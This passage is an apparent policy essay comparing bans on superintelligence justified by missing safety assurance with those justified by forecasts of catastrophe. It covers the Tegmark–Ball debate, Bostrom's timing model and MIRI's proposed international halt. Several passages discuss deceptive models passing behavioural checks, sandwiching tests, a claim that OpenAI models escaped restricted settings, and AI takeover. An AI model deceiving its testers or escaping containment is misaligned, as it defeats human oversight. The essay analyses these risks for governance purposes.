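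A legislature could make the condition more precise by requiring, for example, that nine in ten published AI researchers put the risk below a stated figure. Researchers are far from that level of agreement now. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about a quarter of respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25 per cent or more.

The words "will be done" make the condition stricter than a requirement for licensing a single system. If researchers found a sound way to build a safe superintelligence but expected careless companies to ignore it, they could agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely and still deny that it *will* be. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift the ban, because the signatories ask only that nobody lift it sooner. By contrast, the FDA must approve a drug if no ground for refusal applies.

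Public buy-in has little to do with assurance. Voters might reject a superintelligence because it would take their jobs, even if everyone agreed it was safe. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate hosted by Liron Shapira, Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, acknowledged that the signatories' reasons differed widely. Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior American military officer, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, feared that workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

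Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the Statement is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition fairly well, but not the second. Hardin also reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark concludes that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who did not support the current lack of regulation as an opponent of a race.

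Tegmark says the petition's vagueness was deliberate. People agreed that the law should forbid child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and he hopes that agreement about superintelligence will likewise lead experts to work out the details. This is a good defence of a petition, but legislators still have to settle those details.

In September 2026, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, made a more detailed proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers of advanced AI would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. An earlier Sanders bill, the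 U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Nothing automatically, but both scientific consensus and public buy-in must come first |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, first part | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing |
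| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, second part | Developing other advanced AI | A working federal agency with rules and a review process |
| Data centre bill | Building new data centres | A law that protects the public from the dangers of AI |

None of these proposals contains a risk threshold. The data centre moratorium would end when Congress passed a law, even if that law did little to reduce the risk. Missing assurance alone doesn't justify the permanent ban, and two of its supporters give different reasons for it in the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. His argument is that the gamble is too large, which doesn't require a forecast that AI will be unsafe. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, does make that forecast,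 calling existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

### Affirmative safety

Under the "affirmative safety" approach proposed by Wasil and colleagues, a regulator would set a probability threshold for each category of harm. Their illustrative thresholds include one in 100,000 for loss of control, the same for AI-enabled biological weapons, one in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

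They do not say what period these probabilities cover, or whether each applies to a system, a company or the whole industry. That could make a large difference. If twenty companies each ran a risk of one in 100,000 per year, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about one in 5,000 per year.

Behavioural evidence, one of three kinds of technical evidence that developers would supply, comes from what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice trains a model by giving it feedback on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers that look right to a novice. The experiment simulates supervising a superintelligent model, because even the best human supervisors would be novices compared with such a model.

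Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the tools used to gather it on, say, 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, an unknown number of which are deceptive. A developer could rely on its tools only if they identified the deceptive models. Developmental evidence is about how the developer made the system, and ideally includes mathematical guarantees that come with the design.

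They would also look at a company's security, its emergency plans and its safety culture, which nuclear inspectors already assess by interviewing staff and observing procedures. This organisational evidence would be a poor substitute for the technical evidence, because a conscientious company can still build a system that it does not understand. But a regulator under pressure might accept it anyway, because a company could supply it today.

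Wasil and colleagues propose affirmative safety, which requires a developer to show that risk is acceptably small. They contrast it with a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends stopping development where "catastrophic risks are present". That recommendation applies only once somebody has found such a risk. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the internals of models that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. Researchers have made progress since, but a developer of superintelligence still could not meet the requirement of affirmative safety.

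### How much severity can justify

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio bases the case for caution on the size of the possible harm. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend, and that extinction would be so bad that people should make sure its probability is "infinitesimal". He concludes that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. Experts can accept this argument while disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe.

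Critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss is supposed to justify action however improbable the loss is. Bengio replies that the probability here is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5 per cent, and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. This is a good reply, but it makes his argument rely on a modest forecast. People should worry about more severe harms at lower probabilities, but they still need some reason to think that the harm could happen.

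A regulator can't set the threshold from severity alone either. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case used a threshold of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the threshold for an event that killed 8 billion would be one in 80 trillion. No imaginable evidence would support such a figure. But at Wasil and colleagues' threshold of one in 100,000, the same event would have an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, which many people would consider far too many.

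To choose between these figures, the regulator has to consider what people would lose if it refused. Bengio agrees that a rational decision weighs both benefits and risks. He thinks people should accept a cure for cancer "a bit later" if going faster risks everyone's life. He also writes that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, but that holds only for some values of the risks and benefits.

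### What the rule needs

If missing assurance were enough by itself, the rule would forbid almost everything, even a new chair, so its supporters need positive grounds for thinking that the hazard is credible and severe. They have such grounds for superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes the Statement, told Shapira that the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people was about 0.01 per cent, which is still ten times Wasil and colleagues' illustrative threshold.

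If people can repair a harm or compensate the victims, they can usually let a product onto the market and learn from its failures. Tegmark said this approach had worked for fire and cars, but that nobody would apply it to hydrogen bombs. Ball wanted to rely mainly on liability law, under which a company that recklessly releases a dangerous system has to pay for the damage. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that liability would not help in that case, or if a company caused a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage.

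This agreement helps show where the rule should apply. Courts can deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not with a superintelligence that takes permanent control. Ball would reduce pandemic risk by other means, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. That makes sense for known routes to disaster, but a superintelligence might find one that nobody had thought to guard.

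A rule that companies must prove their AI safe needs a standard that somebody could meet, and superintelligence satisfies this condition least well. Some supporters of the rule want a standard that is impossible to meet by definition. *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023) argued that companies should have to prove their models safe, rather than auditors having to prove them dangerous. A commenter agreed and demanded "100% perfect, 0 failure modes" from any system that might become superintelligent, a standard that no airliner could meet. A threshold of one in 100,000 could be met in principle, but no developer can currently show that a superintelligence would meet it.

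A moratorium can be justified for a time even if nobody can meet its safety standard, since it is meant for such a period. But its supporters should be able to describe evidence that would satisfy them and should pay for the research to obtain it. If they can't describe any, they are defending a permanent ban and should give their reasons for that.

A rule that only careful companies obeyed could make matters worse, so enforcement is essential. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. A national government could enforce both measures against its own companies.

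Enforcement between countries is harder. Bengio says a treaty needs a common interest and a way to verify compliance, which is difficult because software is easy to hide. He sees some hope in the advanced chips used for training, which come from very few suppliers and could contain hardware that runs only approved code. This safeguard would fail if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train AI. It also wouldn't stop a thief from running a stolen model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

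The harm caused by delay must also be tolerable. In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026) concedes that nobody knows for sure whether AI will take control, but wants companies to stop until they have clear evidence of safety. He argues that people can meanwhile benefit from specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Those benefits considerably reduce the harm, though some people would still die of diseases that only a more general system could have cured in time.

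Some of the harm from a delay falls only on companies that wait alone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of them had to wait, none would fall behind the others. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how likely catastrophe is, so the rule's supporters do need to estimate that probability, even if their estimate is far below one half.

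### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

Ball's estimate was 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if companies could legally launch a superintelligence without any regulation. But they argued mostly about whether the rule could work. Tegmark presented it as an "FDA for AI", under which a company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough.

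Ball replied that regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation regulators require a manufacturer to show that an aircraft's parts meet technical standards, down to the chemistry of a turbine blade, but not to prove that the aircraft won't crash. Tegmark said the parts were a means to an end, and that the government wants to know how many hours an aircraft will fly between failures. He is roughly right about the aim of aviation rules. He also described the American target for reactor meltdowns as a legal requirement, which it is not. But Ball's point about parts makes the analogy hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows which measurable properties of a neural network would together make a superintelligence safe.

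He also objected that researchers cannot find out whether a system is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying it in a constrained setting. A ban on development would therefore prevent the research needed to lift it. Tegmark compared advanced AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval. A ban can therefore have exceptions, but the research they allow is only as safe as the laboratory's containment, and OpenAI's models have already escaped from restricted settings.

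Tegmark's comparison with the FDA also fits a ban on sale better than the ban on development that he signed. A better answer to Ball might be to require permission for each increase in capability, so that researchers can test a weaker system before anyone builds a stronger one, much as drug trials proceed in stages. The step to a system that could overpower its testers would still be dangerous.

This problem seems to be why Ball disliked the Statement's conditions more than the ban itself. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he would have kept silent about a call never to build superintelligence. "It is the 'until proven safe' issue that concerns me," Ball wrote, because he did not see how existing research could continue. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who supposed the condition was meant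 to win over people like Ball. Ball's view is understandable, because a conditional ban requires somebody to do the dangerous research and somebody to judge it, while a call never to build something can remain a moral declaration.

Ball's phrase "until proven safe" does not appear in the Statement, though. thezvi, who signed it, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. On his reading, the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". That aim does not require certainty, but Ball's worry about how researchers would get the evidence remains.

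Ball next argued that if only an approved group could do the research, it would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a worldwide government cartel. He thinks a society where a few people control such a powerful tool is much more likely than an AI takeover, and that licensing would make it even more likely. Tegmark instead expected AI companies to compete to be the first to meet the standard, as drug companies do. Whether he is right depends on how the rule is designed. A licence that any company can apply for need not create a monopoly, though expensive safety tests would favour large companies. A single international project with sole permission to experiment would be a monopoly. Power could also become concentrated without any rule, if one company got far ahead of the others.

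Ball doubted that foreign governments would cooperate, and thought the United States would lose a lot by slowing down alone. Tegmark answered that countries can compete for economic and military dominance by building AI tools they control, but that whoever wins the separate race to build an uncontrollable superintelligence loses power to it. He expects the Chinese government to understand this because it is so attached to control. As evidence, he repeated a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China. According to Tegmark, the country's first AI regulations followed within a month, though the timing doesn't show that the warning caused them. His argument works only while governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that thought it had found a way would have a strong reason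 to build one first.

Ball's remaining objection was that legislators could not define superintelligence or a safety standard for it. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and will be better than any person at legal reasoning and programming, without threatening humanity. A ban that defined superintelligence broadly would prohibit such a system. He seems to have a point, because Sanders and Casar's bill covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is arguably already better than the average person in many areas, so a court might apply that definition to products already on sale.

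Tegmark thought the law needn't define superintelligence because it could instead list unacceptable outcomes, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. Ball expected the list to grow as people whose jobs or businesses were at risk from AI used the regulator to block useful technology. Wasil and colleagues' examples include economic shock and misinformation alongside loss of control, which makes this fear more credible.

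Tegmark and Ball came closest to agreement on a very short list of requirements. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with just one, a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government. Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but he wasn't worried about how the court would vote. He was confident because he forecast that a takeover was unlikely, and a court that asked for positive evidence of safety might vote differently.

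Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it if they had known what it would do. He greatly exaggerated the number of American victims, but the comparison is good. A responsible company will hold back a system it knows to be dangerous, but the rule is meant for cases in which the company doesn't know whether the system is dangerous.

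### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including a ban. The principle prohibits anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe, and refusing to act can also cause serious harm. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that holds back a drug may let patients die. Sunstein thinks that people get an answer from the principle only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

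Likewise, nobody can show to an agreed standard that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be safe. It might delay cures, drive research into secret laboratories or produce the kind of tyranny Ball fears. Ball therefore told Shapira that new regulatory systems also have to meet a high burden of proof.

Defenders of the rule reply that it is narrower than the principle Sunstein attacks. It applies only when a hazard is credible, severe and irreversible, and when people can bear the losses from waiting. Sunstein himself defends a limited form of precaution against catastrophe that takes account of costs. For superintelligence, an unnecessary ban would also be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow it. Legislators could repeal the ban and most of the benefits would still be available, whereas allowing superintelligence could lead to extinction, which is permanent.

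Delay also causes some permanent losses, because people who die waiting for a cure won't benefit when it arrives. That loss would be much smaller than the death of everyone, but it may be much more likely, so it has to count. The reply also depends on legislators remaining able to repeal the ban. If enforcing the ban required a world authority that nobody could remove, it might lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and missing assurance would no longer favour either option. A licensing law that any applicant can satisfy, and that lapses unless legislators renew it, carries much less of that danger.

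## What a forecast of catastrophe justifies in policy

A government that accepts a forecast of catastrophe can use it to decide how much delay is worth. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, so the government should wait if

(risk now − risk after waiting) × loss > cost of delay.

Using a forecast of catastrophe to justify a delay requires comparing the harm the catastrophe would do with everything people would give up or suffer because of the wait, including delayed cures and the burden of enforcement. A licensing regulator doesn't make this comparison, and asks only whether a developer has shown that the risk is below a threshold.

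### Three forecasts under two rules

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, a delay would cause a loss of 5, and the regulator's threshold is 0.1 per cent. These figures are invented.

| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Expected-loss rule | Licensing rule today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | Proceed | Refuse |
| 10% | 1% | 9 | Wait | Refuse |
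| 90% | 50% | 40 | Wait, even if delay costs nearly eight times as much | Refuse |

The regulator refuses a licence in every row, and doesn't need to know which row is right to do so. Licensing can therefore be used when experts disagree, but it can also be wasteful. If the risk would fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent, society gives up 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.9 units.

The expected-loss rule avoids this waste, but a government can't apply it without deciding how to weigh competing forecasts. Suppose half its advisers expect waiting to cut the risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and half expect it to cut the risk from 10 to 1 per cent. If the government gives the two views equal weight, waiting avoids an expected loss of 4.95, and it should proceed. If it gives the more pessimistic view 51 per cent of the weight, it should wait. The rule can also favour waiting when catastrophe is unlikely,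 as in the 10 per cent row, so it does not require the forecast claim.

The case for delay depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. If waiting would cut it from 90 to only 89 per cent, the delay would cause a loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1. That does not justify building the system, because the government could also decide never to build it, which is probably the right decision at a risk of 89 per cent. Even if waiting cut the risk from 90 to 50 per cent, the government would still have to decide whether to wait again.

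The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born because of extinction might put the loss at 10,000 units. Even reducing the probability of extinction from 1 to 0.1 per cent would then justify a delay that causes up to 90 units of harm.

### An enforced worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider catastrophe almost certain, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Some of their colleagues at MIRI, including Scher and Abecassis, presented a detailed plan for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at a conference in 2026. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China.

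The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

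Limits on computing would soon fail without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP, which requires no approval, to do what now takes 10²⁴. The coalition would therefore forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview and monitor.

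The halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could then disrupt their projects by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean losing useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating powers that governments could abuse. They also say the halt might last for decades.

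These burdens are easy to justify if the risk is 90 per cent and waiting would greatly reduce it. But Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on the risk of about 10 per cent that many experts estimate. In the worked example, even a delay that removed this risk completely would be worth no more than 10 units. If every five years of the halt did 5 units of harm, the harm would equal the whole benefit after ten years. With a 90 per cent risk, that could take up to 90 years.

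To justify a halt of several decades with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, they need to show that the loss would be larger or the delay less harmful, or make a different kind of argument. They make a different kind when they compare AI with nuclear power, where society takes strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. This argument sets a threshold for acceptable risk, which 10 per cent exceeds regardless of the harm from delay. Elsewhere, though, they say world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

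### Bostrom's calculation in years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same kind of comparison using years of life, counting only the interests of people alive now. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's image of Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

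He assumes that these people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with a safe one. The second figure is how long people would live if their death rate stayed at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If *x* is the chance that a launch would kill everyone, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

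which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. The result does not require much confidence in a cure for ageing. Even if a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of extending lives to 1,400 years, and otherwise changed nothing, the cut-off would still be about 77 per cent.

Governments and companies can also delay the launch, and Bostrom calculates the best length of delay. In his basic model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year until the launch, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year removes 2 percentage points of risk. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but the launch would have had a 20 per cent chance of killing them anyway, so the delay adds only about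 2 percentage points to expected deaths. The two effects nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

In general, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the rate after a safe launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk declines. The starting risk is not in this expression. A pessimist waits longer than an optimist, but launches at the same level of risk, unless the optimist starts below it.

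| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting should end | Best wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Someone who insisted on a threshold of 0.1 per cent would wait much longer. A risk that began at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth of its current level each year would take 59 years to reach that threshold. At Bostrom's constant death rate, about 77 per cent of the people now alive would have died by then.

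His results for very high risks depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait before launching is 17 years. If people also discount future years of life by 3 per cent a year, the best wait rises to 784 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If there is no safety progress and the risk stays at 95 per cent, the same discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

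Bostrom favours developing a capable system quickly and then pausing before release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system capable enough to be worth studying. In one scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for another year, and then more slowly. The best pause is then about four months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 or 95 per cent.

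This assumes that developers can study such a system before it does harm. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains one, because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. If a system might escape during testing, Bostrom's pause would begin too late. Bostrom also models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk, so a system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time. Such tests expose very dangerous systems but barely distinguish between those two. In his eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4 and 21 per cent.

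Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, move development to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. If algorithms and chips improved during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. Scher and colleagues' research ban would reduce the danger from better algorithms, but it would leave nowhere for the work to continue, which Bostrom thinks makes a permanent ban more likely. He is more favourable to a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

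### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematical statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work made them central. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would refuse to accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that builders of superintelligence should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their children and for their parents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out, but he does not consider consent.

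One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another was not persuaded by a concern only for the welfare of existing people, and worried that readers would cite the paper as a case for acceleration. Bostrom replied to the second commenter that he would not defend such a concern as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. The worry about acceleration has some basis, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

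The objection about future generations is serious, because it could turn the loss of 100 units in the worked example into one of 10,000, but it does not rule out every risk. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), treated the choice as one for humanity as a whole, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Someone who gave future generations their full weight might accept that risk but would find Bostrom's 19 per cent far too high.

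### Whether anyone can trust the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody has an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe that is reliable enough to use in policy calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record for extinction by AI. Physics lets scientists extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no such theory covers AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

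Forecasters disagree widely about the risk. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. In the worked example, if waiting would remove nine-tenths of the risk, a government should wait if the chance is 12 per cent and proceed if it is 0.38 per cent.

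A good track record does little to show who is right about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to establish with 95 per cent confidence which was better. Someone with an excellent record on elections could therefore greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters without anyone noticing. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from present AI would reveal little about the future systems that worry people.

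Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify a high estimate of the risk. They reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience, which distributes defences across society, over a treaty to keep AI from spreading, which depends on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures. The Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists other resilience measures, including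 protecting democratic institutions and building the technical and legal capacity for defence.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any defence. Attackers might also have the advantage for a time, even where defenders would eventually win. The dispute also depends on how quickly AI changes society. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will spread this slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities.

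In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities. Hickman notes that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. Probabilities also show when opinion is changing. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is less helpful for superintelligence, because there have been many wars and forecasters could watch the troops gather. Hickman's point about vague words is stronger, since a government has to act on some view of the risk even if nobody writes it down.

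Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event with no precedent. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if such forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk either. He agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also help if it is high. Resilience easily meets the first condition, but it would probably help much less against a superintelligence that could outwit the people running the defences.

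### Whether the objection reaches the assurance rule

Narayanan and Kapoor strengthen the assurance claim in one respect. If nobody can estimate the risk of a superintelligence within a factor of 100, nobody can show that it is below 0.1 per cent, so the regulator under a licensing law would have to refuse permission. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this conclusion only by opposing the licensing law, which they do when they place the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions.

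The objection does apply to the judgement that the hazard is credible, which the assurance rule also needs. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about extinction by invading aliens, so supporters of the rule have to explain why superintelligence is different. Without giving a precise probability, they can point out that companies are trying to build it, that it could overpower people if it worked as planned, and that present models already do harmful things their developers did not intend. These points don't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk. They only have to make it plausible that the risk is well above the threshold, which is much easier, although sceptics can still reject that claim.

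### Where policies part

A legislator who believes only that nobody can certify AI as safe and one who expects catastrophe can support the same moratorium today. Both also have reason to fund safety research and to track AI chips, because a government can't enforce a ban on large training runs without knowing where the chips are. They could still make very different decisions later.

| Question | On missing assurance | On a forecast of catastrophe |
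|---|---|---|
| When does the ban end? | When someone demonstrates that the risk is below the threshold | When more delay would cost more than it saves, or never if the risk stays very high |
| How far should enforcement go? | Far enough to make developers comply, if the side effects are tolerable | As far as the expected loss avoided can justify |
| What if delay becomes cheaper? | The threshold stays the same | The ban can last longer |
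| What if forecasts fall but nobody can demonstrate safety? | The ban continues | The ban may end |

Actual proposals differ less in how they would end than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods worked. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a single monitored project. These conditions are largely about assurance. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

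A forecast of catastrophe matters most for enforcement. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, and that sanctions, with their small risk of war, raise the expected harm of delay from 5 units to 20. A halt would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 90 to 50 per cent, but not if it cut the risk from 10 to 1 per cent. Someone who knows only that nobody can show AI is safe can't tell whether 20 units is too much. That matters less for a national licensing law than for a treaty that might require coercing a nuclear power.

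New evidence can also lead people who agree today to disagree. A serious accident might double the forecast probability of catastrophe and justify stricter enforcement, but a regulator who already refuses every application could not give a stricter answer. A treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would reduce the harm from waiting and, in Bostrom's model, justify a longer pause.

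Someone who holds both claims would face a harder choice if the forecast improved. If better training methods convinced forecasters that the risk had fallen from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, and that waiting longer would reduce it only to 0.1 per cent, the expected-loss rule in the worked example would favour going ahead, but a regulator with a threshold of 0.1 per cent would still refuse. Someone who holds both claims would then have to decide whether the original reason for the ban was the danger or the lack of proof.
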